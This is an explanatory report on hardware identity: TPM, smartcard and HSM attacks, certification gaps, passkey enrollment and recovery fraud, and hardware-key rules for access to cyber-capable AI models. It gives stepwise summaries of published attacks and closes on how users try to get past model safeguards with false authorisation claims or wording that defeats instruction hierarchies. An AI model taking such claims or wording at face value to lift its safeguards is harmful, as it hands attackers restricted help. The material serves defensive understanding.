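*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that some TPMs signed faster when the nonce began with zeros. About one nonce in 16 begins with four zero bits. The researchers kept only the signatures whose timing suggested such a nonce. To recover the private key from an Intel firmware TPM, they needed 78 of these, or about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in total, which took under four minutes to collect. An attack on a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics required about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes.

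They also attacked a server that used an Intel firmware TPM to identify itself to the users of a private network. They recovered the server's key by timing about 45,000 connections from another computer, without running any software on the server. The two computers shared a local network, and a busier or more distant connection would have made the timing harder to measure.

Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM's signing times varied too, but found no way to exploit this. Five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) recovered keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions at close range.

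To compute a signature, the chip needs k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce k. Infineon's code found the inverse by repeated division, and the number of divisions depends on k. In the example with n = 19, a nonce of 3 takes two divisions (19 by 3, then 3 by 1), while a nonce of 7 takes four (19 by 7, 7 by 5, 5 by 2, then 2 by 1). The code first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but Roche could find that number by trying the possibilities.

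In the EUCLEAK attack, Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, recovered a key from a YubiKey 5Ci. His oscilloscope added about €30,000 to the cost, but he is confident that a cheaper one would have worked. EUCLEAK requires access to the device for a few minutes, compared with about ten hours for a similar attack on Google's Titan security key that NinjaLab published in 2021.

The attacker still has to take the security key, open its case and return it before the owner notices. Some YubiKey models are hard to open without destroying them. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker needs that too. The attacker gets a copy of the private key for one account, which works until the owner removes the security key from that account.

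EUCLEAK affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists Yubico's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, before version 2.4.0. Yubico had replaced Infineon's cryptographic code with its own in May 2024, four months before Roche published the attack. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after it leaves the factory, so owners of older keys have to buy a new device or accept the risk. Roche advises people to keep using these keys, because phishing is a much more common danger than someone stealing a key and attacking it with an oscilloscope.

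Some ROCA victims probably followed the advice to switch from RSA to elliptic-curve keys on the same Infineon chips, which left them vulnerable to EUCLEAK. They were still much better off, because EUCLEAK requires physical access to the device, whereas attackers could exploit ROCA remotely.

### Voltage faults and exposed wires

Plundervolt caused errors in Intel processors by lowering their voltage through software. Researchers at TU Berlin also caused errors in AMD's secure processor by lowering its voltage, but they used a cheap circuit board connected to the motherboard.

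The secure processor starts by running permanent code that loads a public key from a separate memory chip and compares the key's hash with a stored value. It then uses the key to check the rest of its firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, report that a well-timed voltage drop during this comparison made the processor accept their own key and run firmware they had written and signed.

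With this control, an attacker can decrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory or extract the secrets behind the chip's attestation keys. An attacker with those secrets can compute the attestation key for every firmware version, so raising the minimum version doesn't shut them out. As with TEE.fail, the secrets could come from a processor the attacker owns. AMD can't update the permanent code. The company acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

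On AMD's PC processors, the secure processor also runs the TPM. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used the same kind of voltage fault to extract the secret that protects everything the TPM stores. They could then open any data sealed to the machine's start-up state, including BitLocker's disk key. An attacker who has done this once to a PC and gets hold of it again only needs to read one memory chip.

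A short PIN gives little protection once an attacker has extracted the TPM's secret. Windows normally limits guesses to one every ten minutes after 32 failures, so trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 19 years. An attacker with the secret can test guesses on other computers with no limit, and BitLocker's protection then depends entirely on the PIN's length and unpredictability. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll did not mix the PIN into the encryption, so breaking the TPM exposed the disk whatever the PIN was. Jacob and colleagues conclude that a good passphrase with no TPM is safer than a TPM with a short PIN.

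A separate TPM chip avoids this attack but sends its responses to the main processor over wires on the motherboard. When BitLocker starts without a PIN, the TPM releases the disk key as designed, and the key crosses these wires unencrypted. In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roth, known online as stacksmashing, used a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist circuit board, to read the key from an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds. Microsoft recommends a PIN against this attack, because the TPM then won't release the key to a thief who simply turns the laptop on.

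### Software flaws in phones and HSMs

Samsung's phones protect app keys with TrustZone, an isolated area of the main processor that runs its own small operating system. TrustZone has little storage, so the keys are encrypted there and then stored in Android. The encryption needs a starting number that must never repeat. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) showed that Samsung had let Android set that number.

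In a toy version, TrustZone encrypts each key digit by adding a secret digit and keeping the last digit of the total. The same starting number always gives the same secret digit. If an app's key digit is 7 and the secret digit is 5, the total is 12, so Android stores a 2. Malware that controls Android then has TrustZone encrypt a 1 with the same starting number. The result is 6, so the secret digit must be 5. Subtracting 5 from the stored 2 gives −3, and adding 10 recovers the key digit, 7.

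Newer models used a safer format, but an attacker could make them go back to the old one. The researchers used a stolen key to get past a WebAuthn sign-in, and estimated that the flaws affected about 100 million phones. Samsung fixed the flaws with updates in August and October 2021. Before that, malware could have copied a key even though Android's attestation correctly reported that the key was in TrustZone.

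An HSM accepts only a small set of commands, but complex software still processes them. *Everybody Be Cool, This Is a Robbery!*, presented in 2019 by Bédrune and Campana of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, describes attacks on one manufacturer's HSM. The researchers sent it malformed commands and found memory errors that gave them full control without logging in. They could then remotely read every key and the administrators' credentials. They also used a flaw in the firmware signature check to install a hidden program that survived later updates. The manufacturer released fixes, but an owner whose HSM had already been attacked could not rely on an update to remove such a program.

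Outsiders find few such flaws partly because they can rarely examine the firmware. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* points out that HSM makers almost never publish it and often encrypt it, sometimes with one key for a whole product line. An attacker who recovers that key can see more of the code than customers can.

### What certification tests

Buyers can't inspect the inside of these devices, so they rely on certificates. The **FIPS 140** standard covers cryptographic modules, which may be chips, boxes or software libraries. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells US agencies to treat data protected by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

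The laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself when it starts and can erase its keys. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require resistance to physical tampering. A validation at Level 1, the lowest, may not cover any hardware. For example, NIST lists physical security as "N/A" in the Level 1 certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library.

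**Common Criteria** is an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a written list of security claims. A higher assurance level, such as EAL 5 instead of EAL 4, means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly. A separate rating describes the capability of the attacker the testers imitated.

Most of the cases above involved certified products. The chips with the ROCA flaw had passed FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria at EAL 5+. The STMicroelectronics TPM had an EAL 4+ certificate that explicitly covered timing attacks. Infineon's leaking code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years, nearly all at the two highest attacker ratings.

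The tests missed these flaws for different reasons. A key with the ROCA pattern signs and decrypts correctly, so a test that checks only its outputs will pass it. The researchers found the pattern by comparing many keys from the same chips. The timing leaks are harder to excuse, because resistance to them was part of what the laboratories certified. EUCLEAK took two years of work, including a long study of a similar smartcard on which Roche could choose the private key. An evaluation on a commercial schedule may not allow time for that much work.

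Much of a device's code is also outside what the laboratory examines. Unmitigated Risk, whose author advises the security company Binarly, gives the example of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts many embedded devices. Several products with FIPS 140-3 certificates use it. In 2026 Binarly found new flaws in how U-Boot handles firmware files before and during the signature check. The cryptography was sound, but an attacker could exploit the code around it. A certificate may name the product's version of U-Boot without showing whether the manufacturer has fixed the flaws.

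Certification introduced a flaw in one YubiKey. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes the certified model as weaker than the consumer one. In 2019 Yubico disclosed that the self-tests FIPS requires left predictable data where the device expected random numbers. As a result, the nonce in the first ECDSA signature after power-up could have up to 80 predictable bits. Yubico replaced the affected keys.

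A certificate also covers only one version, so a manufacturer that fixes a flaw may have to ship code that no laboratory has evaluated yet. Infineon had a patch when Roche published, but NinjaLab noted that the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A customer who insisted on certified code would have had to keep the leaking version. 808bits still calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum, because the scheme drove out a generation of worthless products.

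### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, and the older certificates moved together to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). US agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but need a FIPS 140-3 module for new ones. The change made no device less secure, but a manufacturer without a new certificate can lose government sales. In June, Yubico (2026) announced FIPS 140-3 validation for the certified version of its YubiHSM 2.

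Replacements take time. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. The first version of the OpenSSL library with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, came out in April 2025. It received its FIPS 140-3 certificate 19 months later, and companies that build OpenSSL into their products still have to test and release their own updates.

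### One device or millions

EUCLEAK, TPM wiretaps and faulTPM all require an attacker to steal each victim's device, so they suit spying on a few important people. For most owners, the main defence is to notice that a device is missing and cancel its keys.

Attackers could exploit ROCA without stealing a device, but they had to pay to break each key. A 2,048-bit key would have cost $20,000 to break, and 1,000 of them $20 million, so the danger was greatest for valuable keys, such as those that sign software. Once malware controls a phone, exploiting a flaw like Samsung's costs the attacker almost nothing, although gaining control of millions of phones is difficult.

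A manufacturer's own keys are another shared weakness, as the leaked Android attestation keys showed. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports a similar loss at Keystone, which makes devices that hold cryptocurrency keys. Without having to break the hardware in customers' hands, hackers breached the company's website and stole the key that proves a device is genuine, along with the records of 25,964 buyers. Counterfeit devices could then pass Keystone's check, and the hackers had a list of people to send them to.

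The largest dependency these devices share is mathematical. WebAuthn security keys commonly sign on a single elliptic curve, P-256, so if someone could compute private keys from public keys on that curve, they could imitate devices from every manufacturer without touching one. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to move to post-quantum algorithms. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that the guidance reflects a break of elliptic-curve systems, but "almost certainly not a break that exposes operational systems". Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, without giving details. This claim is second-hand, and nobody has published a method. Petersson advises owners to treat P-256 as suspect and plan a replacement, but still considers a YubiKey one of the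 best defences available.

NIST was already planning to phase out these algorithms. It will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Hardware will be slow to follow. Only 23 of the records Hurst counted include the main post-quantum algorithms, and just six of those are for HSMs. A security key whose firmware can't be updated will never gain the new algorithms, so its owner will have to replace it and register the replacement with every account.

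## Does a device key show who is using the device?

A device key shows that a device signed a request, but not who was using the device. A service has to make further assumptions to conclude that a particular person approved the request, and the signature supports only some of them. Attackers rarely need to break the key, because they can exploit the assumptions instead.

### From a signature to consent

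In the earlier purchasing example, a server has a valid signature over a manager's €50 order. The server needs to determine whether the manager agreed to the payment.

| What the server needs to know | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the registered key sign? | The signature matches the stored public key | Someone may have copied the key |
| Was the device involved? | Attestation that the key can't leave the hardware | Malware or a remote user may have sent the request |
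| Did someone touch the device? | The user presence flag | Anyone could have touched it |
| Did an enrolled person unlock it? | The user verification flag | Several people may know the PIN or have stored a fingerprint |
| Was that person the manager? | The company's checks at registration | An impostor may have registered the key |
| Was the manager willing? | Nothing in the signature | Someone may have threatened the manager |
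| Did the manager see the €50 order? | The order's hash in the signed data | The screen may have shown a different order |

An impostor who registers a key of their own can pass the first four checks without faking anything.

W3C defines the presence test as one that gives a yes-or-no result and can't recognise a person. User verification is meant to distinguish individual users, but it gives the website no "concrete identification" of them. If the same passkey passes verification twice, the website may conclude that the same "user" signed in both times, but W3C warns that this user may be several people who share the device.

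W3C also tells websites not to count the verification flag as a sign-in factor the first time a passkey sets it, because they have no reason yet to trust the device's check. They should first ask for another proof of similar strength.

Consent is harder still. W3C's definition includes reading and understanding the prompt, which no authenticator can measure.

### What the service learns from a fingerprint

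When a person signs in with a fingerprint, the phone compares it with a stored record and, if they match, signs with the private key. The website receives only the verification flag, not the fingerprint or a name, and the flag is the same if the person enters a PIN. NIST recommends this local comparison because a central database would expose many people to a single attack, but it also means the website can't check whose fingerprint was used.

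The comparison can also go wrong. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, but this applies to a stranger who simply tries their own finger or face. Fingerprints and faces aren't secret, and an attacker can make a copy from a touched object or a photograph. NIST recommends that devices accept fewer than 7% of such fakes in testing. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about half the time:

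1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Real attempts aren't independent, because a good fake may work immediately and a bad one may never work. NIST requires devices that detect fakes to impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after ten failures in a row, and to turn biometrics off after 100.

A PIN has a stricter limit of ten wrong guesses. If the owner chose four digits at random, ten guesses would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the PIN. But a colleague who has watched the owner type it can enter it correctly on the first try.

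Even a correct match may not show that the owner meant to sign in, because a phone's camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. NIST therefore requires a separate action, such as tapping a button, to stop malware from using the key without the owner's knowledge.

### Malware that gets a TPM to sign

*Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, shows what can happen when a hardware key signs without such an action. It describes an attack on the synced passkeys that Google's password manager provides in Chrome on Windows computers with a TPM.

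In this system, the computer stores the passkeys' private keys encrypted. Only Google's cloud authenticator, which runs in an enclave on Google's servers, is supposed to decrypt them and sign for the user. Chrome proves that a request comes from a registered computer by signing it with one of two TPM keys. The identity key works without any action by the user, while the verification key works only after Windows has checked a PIN, fingerprint or face.

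The attack uses the identity key:

1. Malware on the victim's computer copies the encrypted passkey records and a file containing the identity key, which only that computer's TPM can decrypt. It doesn't need administrator rights.
2. On another computer, the attacker starts to sign in to the victim's account and receives the website's challenge.
3. The attacker connects to Google's cloud authenticator and sends the malware the data that the identity key has to sign.
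4. The malware loads the key into the TPM through ordinary Windows functions and gets a signature. The victim sees no prompt.
5. The cloud authenticator accepts the request and signs the website's challenge, and the attacker signs in.

Olshtein's demonstration used the TPM to produce signatures without extracting its key. The website received a valid passkey signature, but the user-verification flag was not set, so GitHub refused the sign-in. Many websites request user verification but don't require it, and would have accepted the sign-in. eBay required verification but didn't check the flag properly, so the demonstration succeeded there. eBay has since fixed this.

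Olshtein also found a way to get the flag set. If malware deletes Chrome's passkey file, Chrome has to register the computer again the next time the victim uses a passkey. The victim enters a recovery PIN, but Chrome doesn't create the new verification key until the passkey use after that, so that people don't face two PIN requests in a row. Before then, the attacker can register a verification key made on a different computer. The cloud authenticator didn't require attestation that this key was in secure hardware, and it accepted the attacker's signatures as proof that the victim had unlocked the device, even when the victim's computer was off.

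During re-registration, the master key that protects all the victim's synced passkeys passed through Chrome's memory unencrypted, where malware could copy it. An attacker with this key could decrypt every current passkey and any that the victim added later. After Olshtein's report, Google removed the master key from a Chrome log, but the key still reached the computer's memory, and Google had no way to replace it.

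All these attacks start with malware on the victim's computer, and Olshtein tested only Google's synced passkeys in Chrome on Windows. A security key that requires a physical touch would not have signed silently. The owner would still have to refuse bad requests, however, and *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* (Grafnetter, 2026) found that malware can flood users with trustworthy-looking Windows prompts until they approve one.

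### Are these flaws in passkeys?

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, argues in a general reply to such research that the weaknesses it exposes lie outside passkeys themselves. In his view, the researchers compromise a browser, a device or a badly built application, which would put any sign-in method at risk. He says that no report has found a vulnerability in the cryptography or the technical standards, and recommends certified products and better protection for devices.

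The reply applies to eBay's mistake, since under the WebAuthn standard a website that requires verification is supposed to check the flag. It applies less well to Google's cloud authenticator, which holds and uses the passkeys and so is part of the passkey system. Its failure to check new verification keys let an attacker turn a temporary infection into lasting access. The distinction also does little to help a website, which receives a valid signature wherever the weakness lies.

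### Registering the attacker's own passkey

An attacker who can register a new passkey on a victim's account doesn't need to misuse the victim's own passkey. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a criminal group that has attempted this since April 2026. Okta, the sign-in company where Bordjiba works, saw the group target companies in industries from healthcare to aviation, mainly to steal data and demand money for it.

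A caller tells an employee to set up a new passkey and directs them to a copy of their company's Microsoft sign-in page. An operator watches what the employee types and probably enters it on the real page within seconds. If Microsoft asks for a text-message code, the operator makes the fake page ask for one too. The employee then goes through what looks like passkey setup. The fake page may ask them to save a "recovery key" made of random words and confirm the last word, though Microsoft's system doesn't use such a key. Okta thinks this keeps the employee busy while the attacker registers a passkey on the real account.

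Microsoft emails the account's owner about every new passkey, but this employee is expecting one. The attacker can also give the passkey a harmless-looking name. The attacker's story became more believable in May, when Microsoft began letting administrators run campaigns that prompt employees to register passkeys.

Okta inferred much of this from the phishing kit's code and did not directly observe any compromised Microsoft accounts. Its findings are good evidence of what the group was trying to do, but not of how often it succeeded.

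NIST has two rules that address this kind of fraud. Before adding a new authenticator, a service must have the user sign in at the highest assurance level the account supports, or at the new authenticator's level if that is lower. It must also notify the user through a separate channel. If the account's strongest method is a password and a code, the caller can satisfy the first rule by relaying both to the service, and the cover story makes the notification less effective. The rules protect better when the user already has a phishing-resistant method and the service requires it before adding another.

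Delitz (2026) explains in *Passkey Enrollment*, an article for the passkey company Corbado, that resetting a password makes a stolen copy useless but leaves the attacker's newly registered passkey in place. Delitz advises services to restrict the account and end its sessions before resetting the password.

### Can users find an intruder's passkey?

Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper. They recruited 31 people: 13 local residents, 11 technical students and seven consultants from a clinic that helps survivors of domestic abuse secure their accounts. All had at least a bachelor's degree.

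Each participant had an hour to help a pretend friend or client whose Google, PayPal or LinkedIn account showed suspicious activity. The researchers had used the victim's password to add a passkey from an iPhone and left an iPhone session signed in. To secure the account, participants had to remove that passkey, change the password and end the session. On Google, they also had to remove the attacker's recovery email address. Most participants investigated two services, for a total of 59 investigations.

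None of the 31 participants fully secured an account without help. Twenty needed help to identify the intruder's passkey, across 25 investigations. With help, 30 participants removed it.

The services' screens caused much of the trouble. Google labelled both passkeys "iCloud Keychain", and one participant concluded that there was a single passkey on two devices. The button in Google's warning email led to a security check that didn't cover passkeys. Six of the thirteen people who completed this check then thought the account was safe. One version of the check showed no recent changes to the security settings. LinkedIn sent a code when the attacker added the passkey, but its email didn't mention passkeys.

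PayPal and LinkedIn also told participants to delete the passkey from the device that held it. Participants could not do this because the attacker had the device, but removing the passkey from the account was enough. Six participants thought a new password would remove all passkeys. Twenty-two removed the owner's passkey along with the attacker's.

This was a small study in one US city, with test accounts on laboratory computers. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't give a real-world failure rate, which Daffalla and colleagues think is probably higher than the one they observed. Their participants were unusually well educated, which supports that view, though people checking their own accounts might recognise their devices more quickly.

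Several of the clinic's consultants preferred to discuss the passkey with the client before removing it. An abusive partner would notice the loss of access and might become more dangerous.

### Lending, theft and coercion

People who know the owner can often use the owner's passkey without registering their own. A couple may both store fingerprints on one tablet, or an assistant may know the manager's PIN. The website can't detect this, because WebAuthn has no reliable signal that a device is shared. Delitz warns that a passkey saved in a shared Windows profile may work for anyone who can unlock that profile. Signing out of the website doesn't remove the passkey.

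A thief who takes a security key can use it immediately if the website asks only for a touch. If the website also requires a PIN, the owner has some time to report the theft. NIST tells services to treat a lost authenticator as stolen and to cancel it promptly. Services should let the owner report the loss using only one factor, such as a password, because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake.

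Even when user verification works perfectly, it cannot show whether the user was coerced. A manager who unlocks a phone under threat produces the same flag as one who unlocks it willingly. Someone could also press a sleeping owner's finger to the sensor, whereas a PIN requires the owner to be awake. A more accurate fingerprint reader would solve neither problem. For a large payment, a company could require approval from a second person in another place, as an HSM quorum does.

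### Company laptops in someone else's home

In one kind of hiring fraud, a remote worker gets a job under a false identity and has the employer send a laptop to an accomplice's home. The accomplice keeps it switched on and online, and the worker operates it from another country. Investigators call a home with many such computers a laptop farm.

Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas between 21 and 25 September and seized 187 laptops and other devices used by North Korean workers. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrests of two Americans accused of helping North Korean workers steal identities and get jobs, according to The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026). Prosecutors say the pair helped a group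 of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, including cybersecurity firms, in 17 states. The department has not said whether the arrests and the Texas raids are connected.

Hardware identity could make such a worker look more trustworthy. The laptop is genuine, is listed in the employer's register, and may have started with approved software. A location check based on signal delay would correctly place it in the United States. If the employer requires a security key, the accomplice can touch it when the worker asks, though someone then has to be available at every sign-in. The employer can look for remote-control software, but an accomplice could instead attach a device that copies the screen and imitates a keyboard. The signatures would also look the same if an AI agent were operating the laptop.

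### Identity checks and trusted displays

Identity proofing connects an account to a person by checking their documents and often comparing their face with them. If a service does this before it accepts a passkey, an intruder who has only a stolen password and code can't register one. Delitz suggests asking for an official credential, such as a mobile driving licence, from a digital wallet immediately before registration.

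Remote identity proofing has limits when criminals prepare for it. North Korean workers use stolen or purchased identities, and *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews. If an employer hands over the laptop in person, someone who matches the documents has to appear, but that person could still give the laptop to someone else afterwards.

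Repeated checks address this later handover. The simplest is a new PIN or fingerprint check before each sensitive action, which shows that someone who can unlock the device is still there. To check whether it is the same person, the service must compare a new face or fingerprint sample with one it collected during identity proofing. The service then holds biometric data centrally, so users lose the privacy of matching on the device. NIST also requires such a service to authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before taking the sample, since malware could otherwise substitute a recording for live camera input.

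A trusted display addresses a different problem, malware that changes what the owner sees. The device that holds the key has its own screen, receives the whole order and computes the hash itself. In the earlier example, malware showed the manager €50 on the computer but requested a signature for €90. This device would show €90, and the manager could refuse. This works only if the manager reads the small screen and the order contains enough information to judge. For example, a manager who sees the correct amount next to an unfamiliar account number may not realize that the money is going to a criminal.

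### Recovery

An owner who loses a device also loses any key that can't be copied from it. The service then needs another way to let the owner in, and an attacker may be able to use it too. A stricter recovery procedure keeps out more impostors but also locks out more owners.

NIST recognises four kinds of recovery: a code that the owner saved in advance, a code sent to the owner's registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and repeated identity proofing. For illustration, suppose the owner has a 10% chance of losing access to any one method and an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining access to it. If the methods fail independently, the results are as follows.

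| What the service requires | Owner locked out | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One particular method | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two methods | 1% | About 2% |
| Both of two methods | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three methods | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Accepting either of two methods helps a forgetful owner but gives an attacker two methods to try. Requiring any two of three makes both lockout and break-in less likely than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the methods aren't independent. A person who keeps a passkey, email and recovery codes on one phone can lose all three at once, and someone who breaks into the email account may receive both the recovery code and the warning about it. NIST therefore requires a warning by post when the only other address on file is the one that received the code.

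Waiting periods give the owner time to react to a warning. Delitz cites Google's statement that some new passkeys may take up to seven days to become available for sign-in. An honest owner who has lost every other device has to wait just as long. NIST also recommends that services encourage people to keep at least two ways to sign in, so that they rarely need recovery.

A service can repeat identity proofing only if it has already checked the owner's identity. A service that never asked for a name protects its users' privacy, but it can't later use a passport to tell the owner from an impostor. A user of such a service who loses every device, recovery code and recovery contact can't recover the account.

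## How do AI services use hardware identity?

AI services use hardware identity for both users and servers. Users sign in with a security key to show that they hold an account the company has approved for a restricted model. Servers use remote attestation to show which software they run, so that users can trust them with private data and developers with model weights.

### OpenAI's hardware key rule

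OpenAI runs a programme for security professionals called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak initiative. People who defend networks often need the same help as attackers, such as a working exploit to test whether a patch works. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards block many of these requests, so it gives approved users models that refuse fewer of them. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity.

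In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how many of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, its models completed at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main model, completed 1.5% on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95%. An attacker who takes over an approved account can therefore get help that ordinary users can't.

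OpenAI tightened its sign-in rules in stages. On 30 April 2026 it launched Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also protects its coding agent, Codex. From 1 June, individual members who used the most capable cyber models had to turn it on, but OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) still allowed passkeys held in software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the model's launch post, announced on 9 July that these members would need "hardware-backed passkeys" by 1 September or return to default access. In August OpenAI applied the rule to every individual Daybreak account. Yubico (2026), which sells OpenAI-branded security keys, announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect, though OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

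To turn on Advanced Account Security, a user registers at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and saves recovery keys. OpenAI then signs the account out everywhere. It turns off passwords, email and text-message codes, and email recovery, so a phishing site can't push the user towards a weaker method. It also shortens sessions and emails the user about new sign-ins.

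An owner who loses every security key can enter a recovery key to get back in. Each recovery key works once, and the account stays locked for 48 hours after anyone enters it, whether the owner or a thief. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, support staff can't reset the password or add a sign-in method, so an impostor can't persuade them to do it. An owner who loses all the security and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

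Members who turn the setting off, or remove their only qualifying hardware key, lose their Daybreak approval. They have to repeat the identity check to reapply, and OpenAI may refuse them.

### Does OpenAI check that the key is hardware?

OpenAI verifies a security key's attestation when the user registers the key. Its July announcement didn't mention attestation, and in August its instructions asked only for a "FIDO-compliant physical security key". By November, OpenAI had added three conditions. The key's model must have a current FIDO2 certification, its private keys must not be exportable, and the key must supply signed information about its model that OpenAI can verify. If the browser asks permission to share that information, the user has to agree.

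A passkey on a phone or computer doesn't count, even if the device keeps it in an enclave. OpenAI also excludes the TrustKey T110 and T120, which appear to be certified, without giving a reason. The attestation check should also block forged registrations like the ones Helme demonstrated.

The published rule has a gap because it covers which keys members register but not which one they use. OpenAI lets members keep other passkeys for signing in, and the second method can be a synced passkey. If that passkey also opens a Daybreak session, an attacker who steals it through the owner's cloud account doesn't need the hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the hardware key as mandatory for authentication, but OpenAI's instructions don't require it at each sign-in. OpenAI could easily add that requirement, since a website can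 identify which registered key produced a signature.

### The person behind the account

The security key protects an account after OpenAI has decided to trust its owner. Biometric Update reports that this decision starts with a government ID check, run by the identity company Persona, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can improve security for others.

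A strong key can't correct a mistake in verification. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. Any hardware keys on those accounts had been protecting access that OpenAI hadn't properly checked.

Yubico argues that hardware keys disrupt the trade in compromised accounts, and the FIDO Alliance also expects them to make such accounts more expensive to resell. Both organisations promote security keys, but the argument is sound for stolen accounts, since a buyer can't sign in with a password alone. It is weaker when an approved member sells access, because the member could post the key to the buyer or register the buyer's own key as the second method. Even then, the rule limits the scale of the trade, because a seller can give one password to many buyers but has to supply each with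 a physical key or shared use of one.

### Organisations and their API keys

In April, OpenAI let organisations instead "attest" that their staff sign in with a phishing-resistant method. Here, "attest" means that the organisation promises this, without a signature from any hardware.

Organisations that build the models into their own software use an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the organisation's account turns on Daybreak for a particular project, and approved people or services then use that project's API key. Anyone who copies the key can use it, as with an access token. An organisation's server may therefore reach the more powerful Red models with a string that malware could copy, even though an individual researcher needs a physical key to use Daybreak Blue.

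OpenAI has a practical reason for this, because using a security key requires a physical touch, which a server can't provide. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newer specialist model, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so someone with stolen credentials would have to send requests through the organisation's network. Mutual TLS with the private key in an HSM would tie access more closely to the organisation's hardware.

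### Access rules at Anthropic and Google

Press reports describe other conditions on access to Anthropic's strongest models. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls Anthropic's Mythos model tightly restricted and OpenAI's programme more open, though still gated. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic then softened this rule with a plan to let companies store the data themselves or with certain cloud providers. Keeping records helps a company find misuse after sign-in, regardless of who is using the account or which device they are using.

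Google's nearest equivalent to Advanced Account Security is its Advanced Protection Program. Since 2017, the program has let people at high risk, such as journalists and campaign staff, restrict sign-in to security keys, and it now accepts passkeys too. Google created the program to protect accounts in general, years before the company had AI models to restrict access to.

### Why a model can't judge a typed claim

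A user could try to skip these checks by typing "I am an authorised penetration tester" into the conversation. The model cannot verify this, because a criminal could type the same words and the model has no other information about the user.

A claim to be authorised may carry some information at first. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask a model for an exploit, 90 are defenders and 10 are attackers. If 45 of the defenders and one of the attackers say they are authorised, about 98% of the people who make the claim are defenders. Once attackers learn that the claim works, all ten make it alongside the same 45 defenders, and the share of defenders falls to 82%. That is lower than the 90% the model could have assumed without reading the claim.

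A signature does not lose its value in this way, because attackers who know exactly what to sign still cannot sign it without the key.

A model that can run code could verify a signature pasted into the conversation, but it would also need a fresh challenge and a reliable list of public keys. It would then have to distinguish the real result from text the user typed to imitate it. Developers label their own instructions, user messages and tool output separately, and train models to treat them differently. Models learn this imperfectly, and attackers have repeatedly found wording that gets around it.

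The service around the model should therefore do the checking:

1. The user signs in, and the service verifies the signature against the public key stored with the account.
2. The service looks up the account's access level in its own records.
3. When a request arrives, the service uses that level to choose the model and the safeguards. It ignores anything the text says about the user's authority.
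4. If the model needs to know the level, the service writes it in a part of the instructions that users can't edit.

The third step is safer than relying on the fourth, because a model can't be persuaded to ignore a limit that other software enforces.

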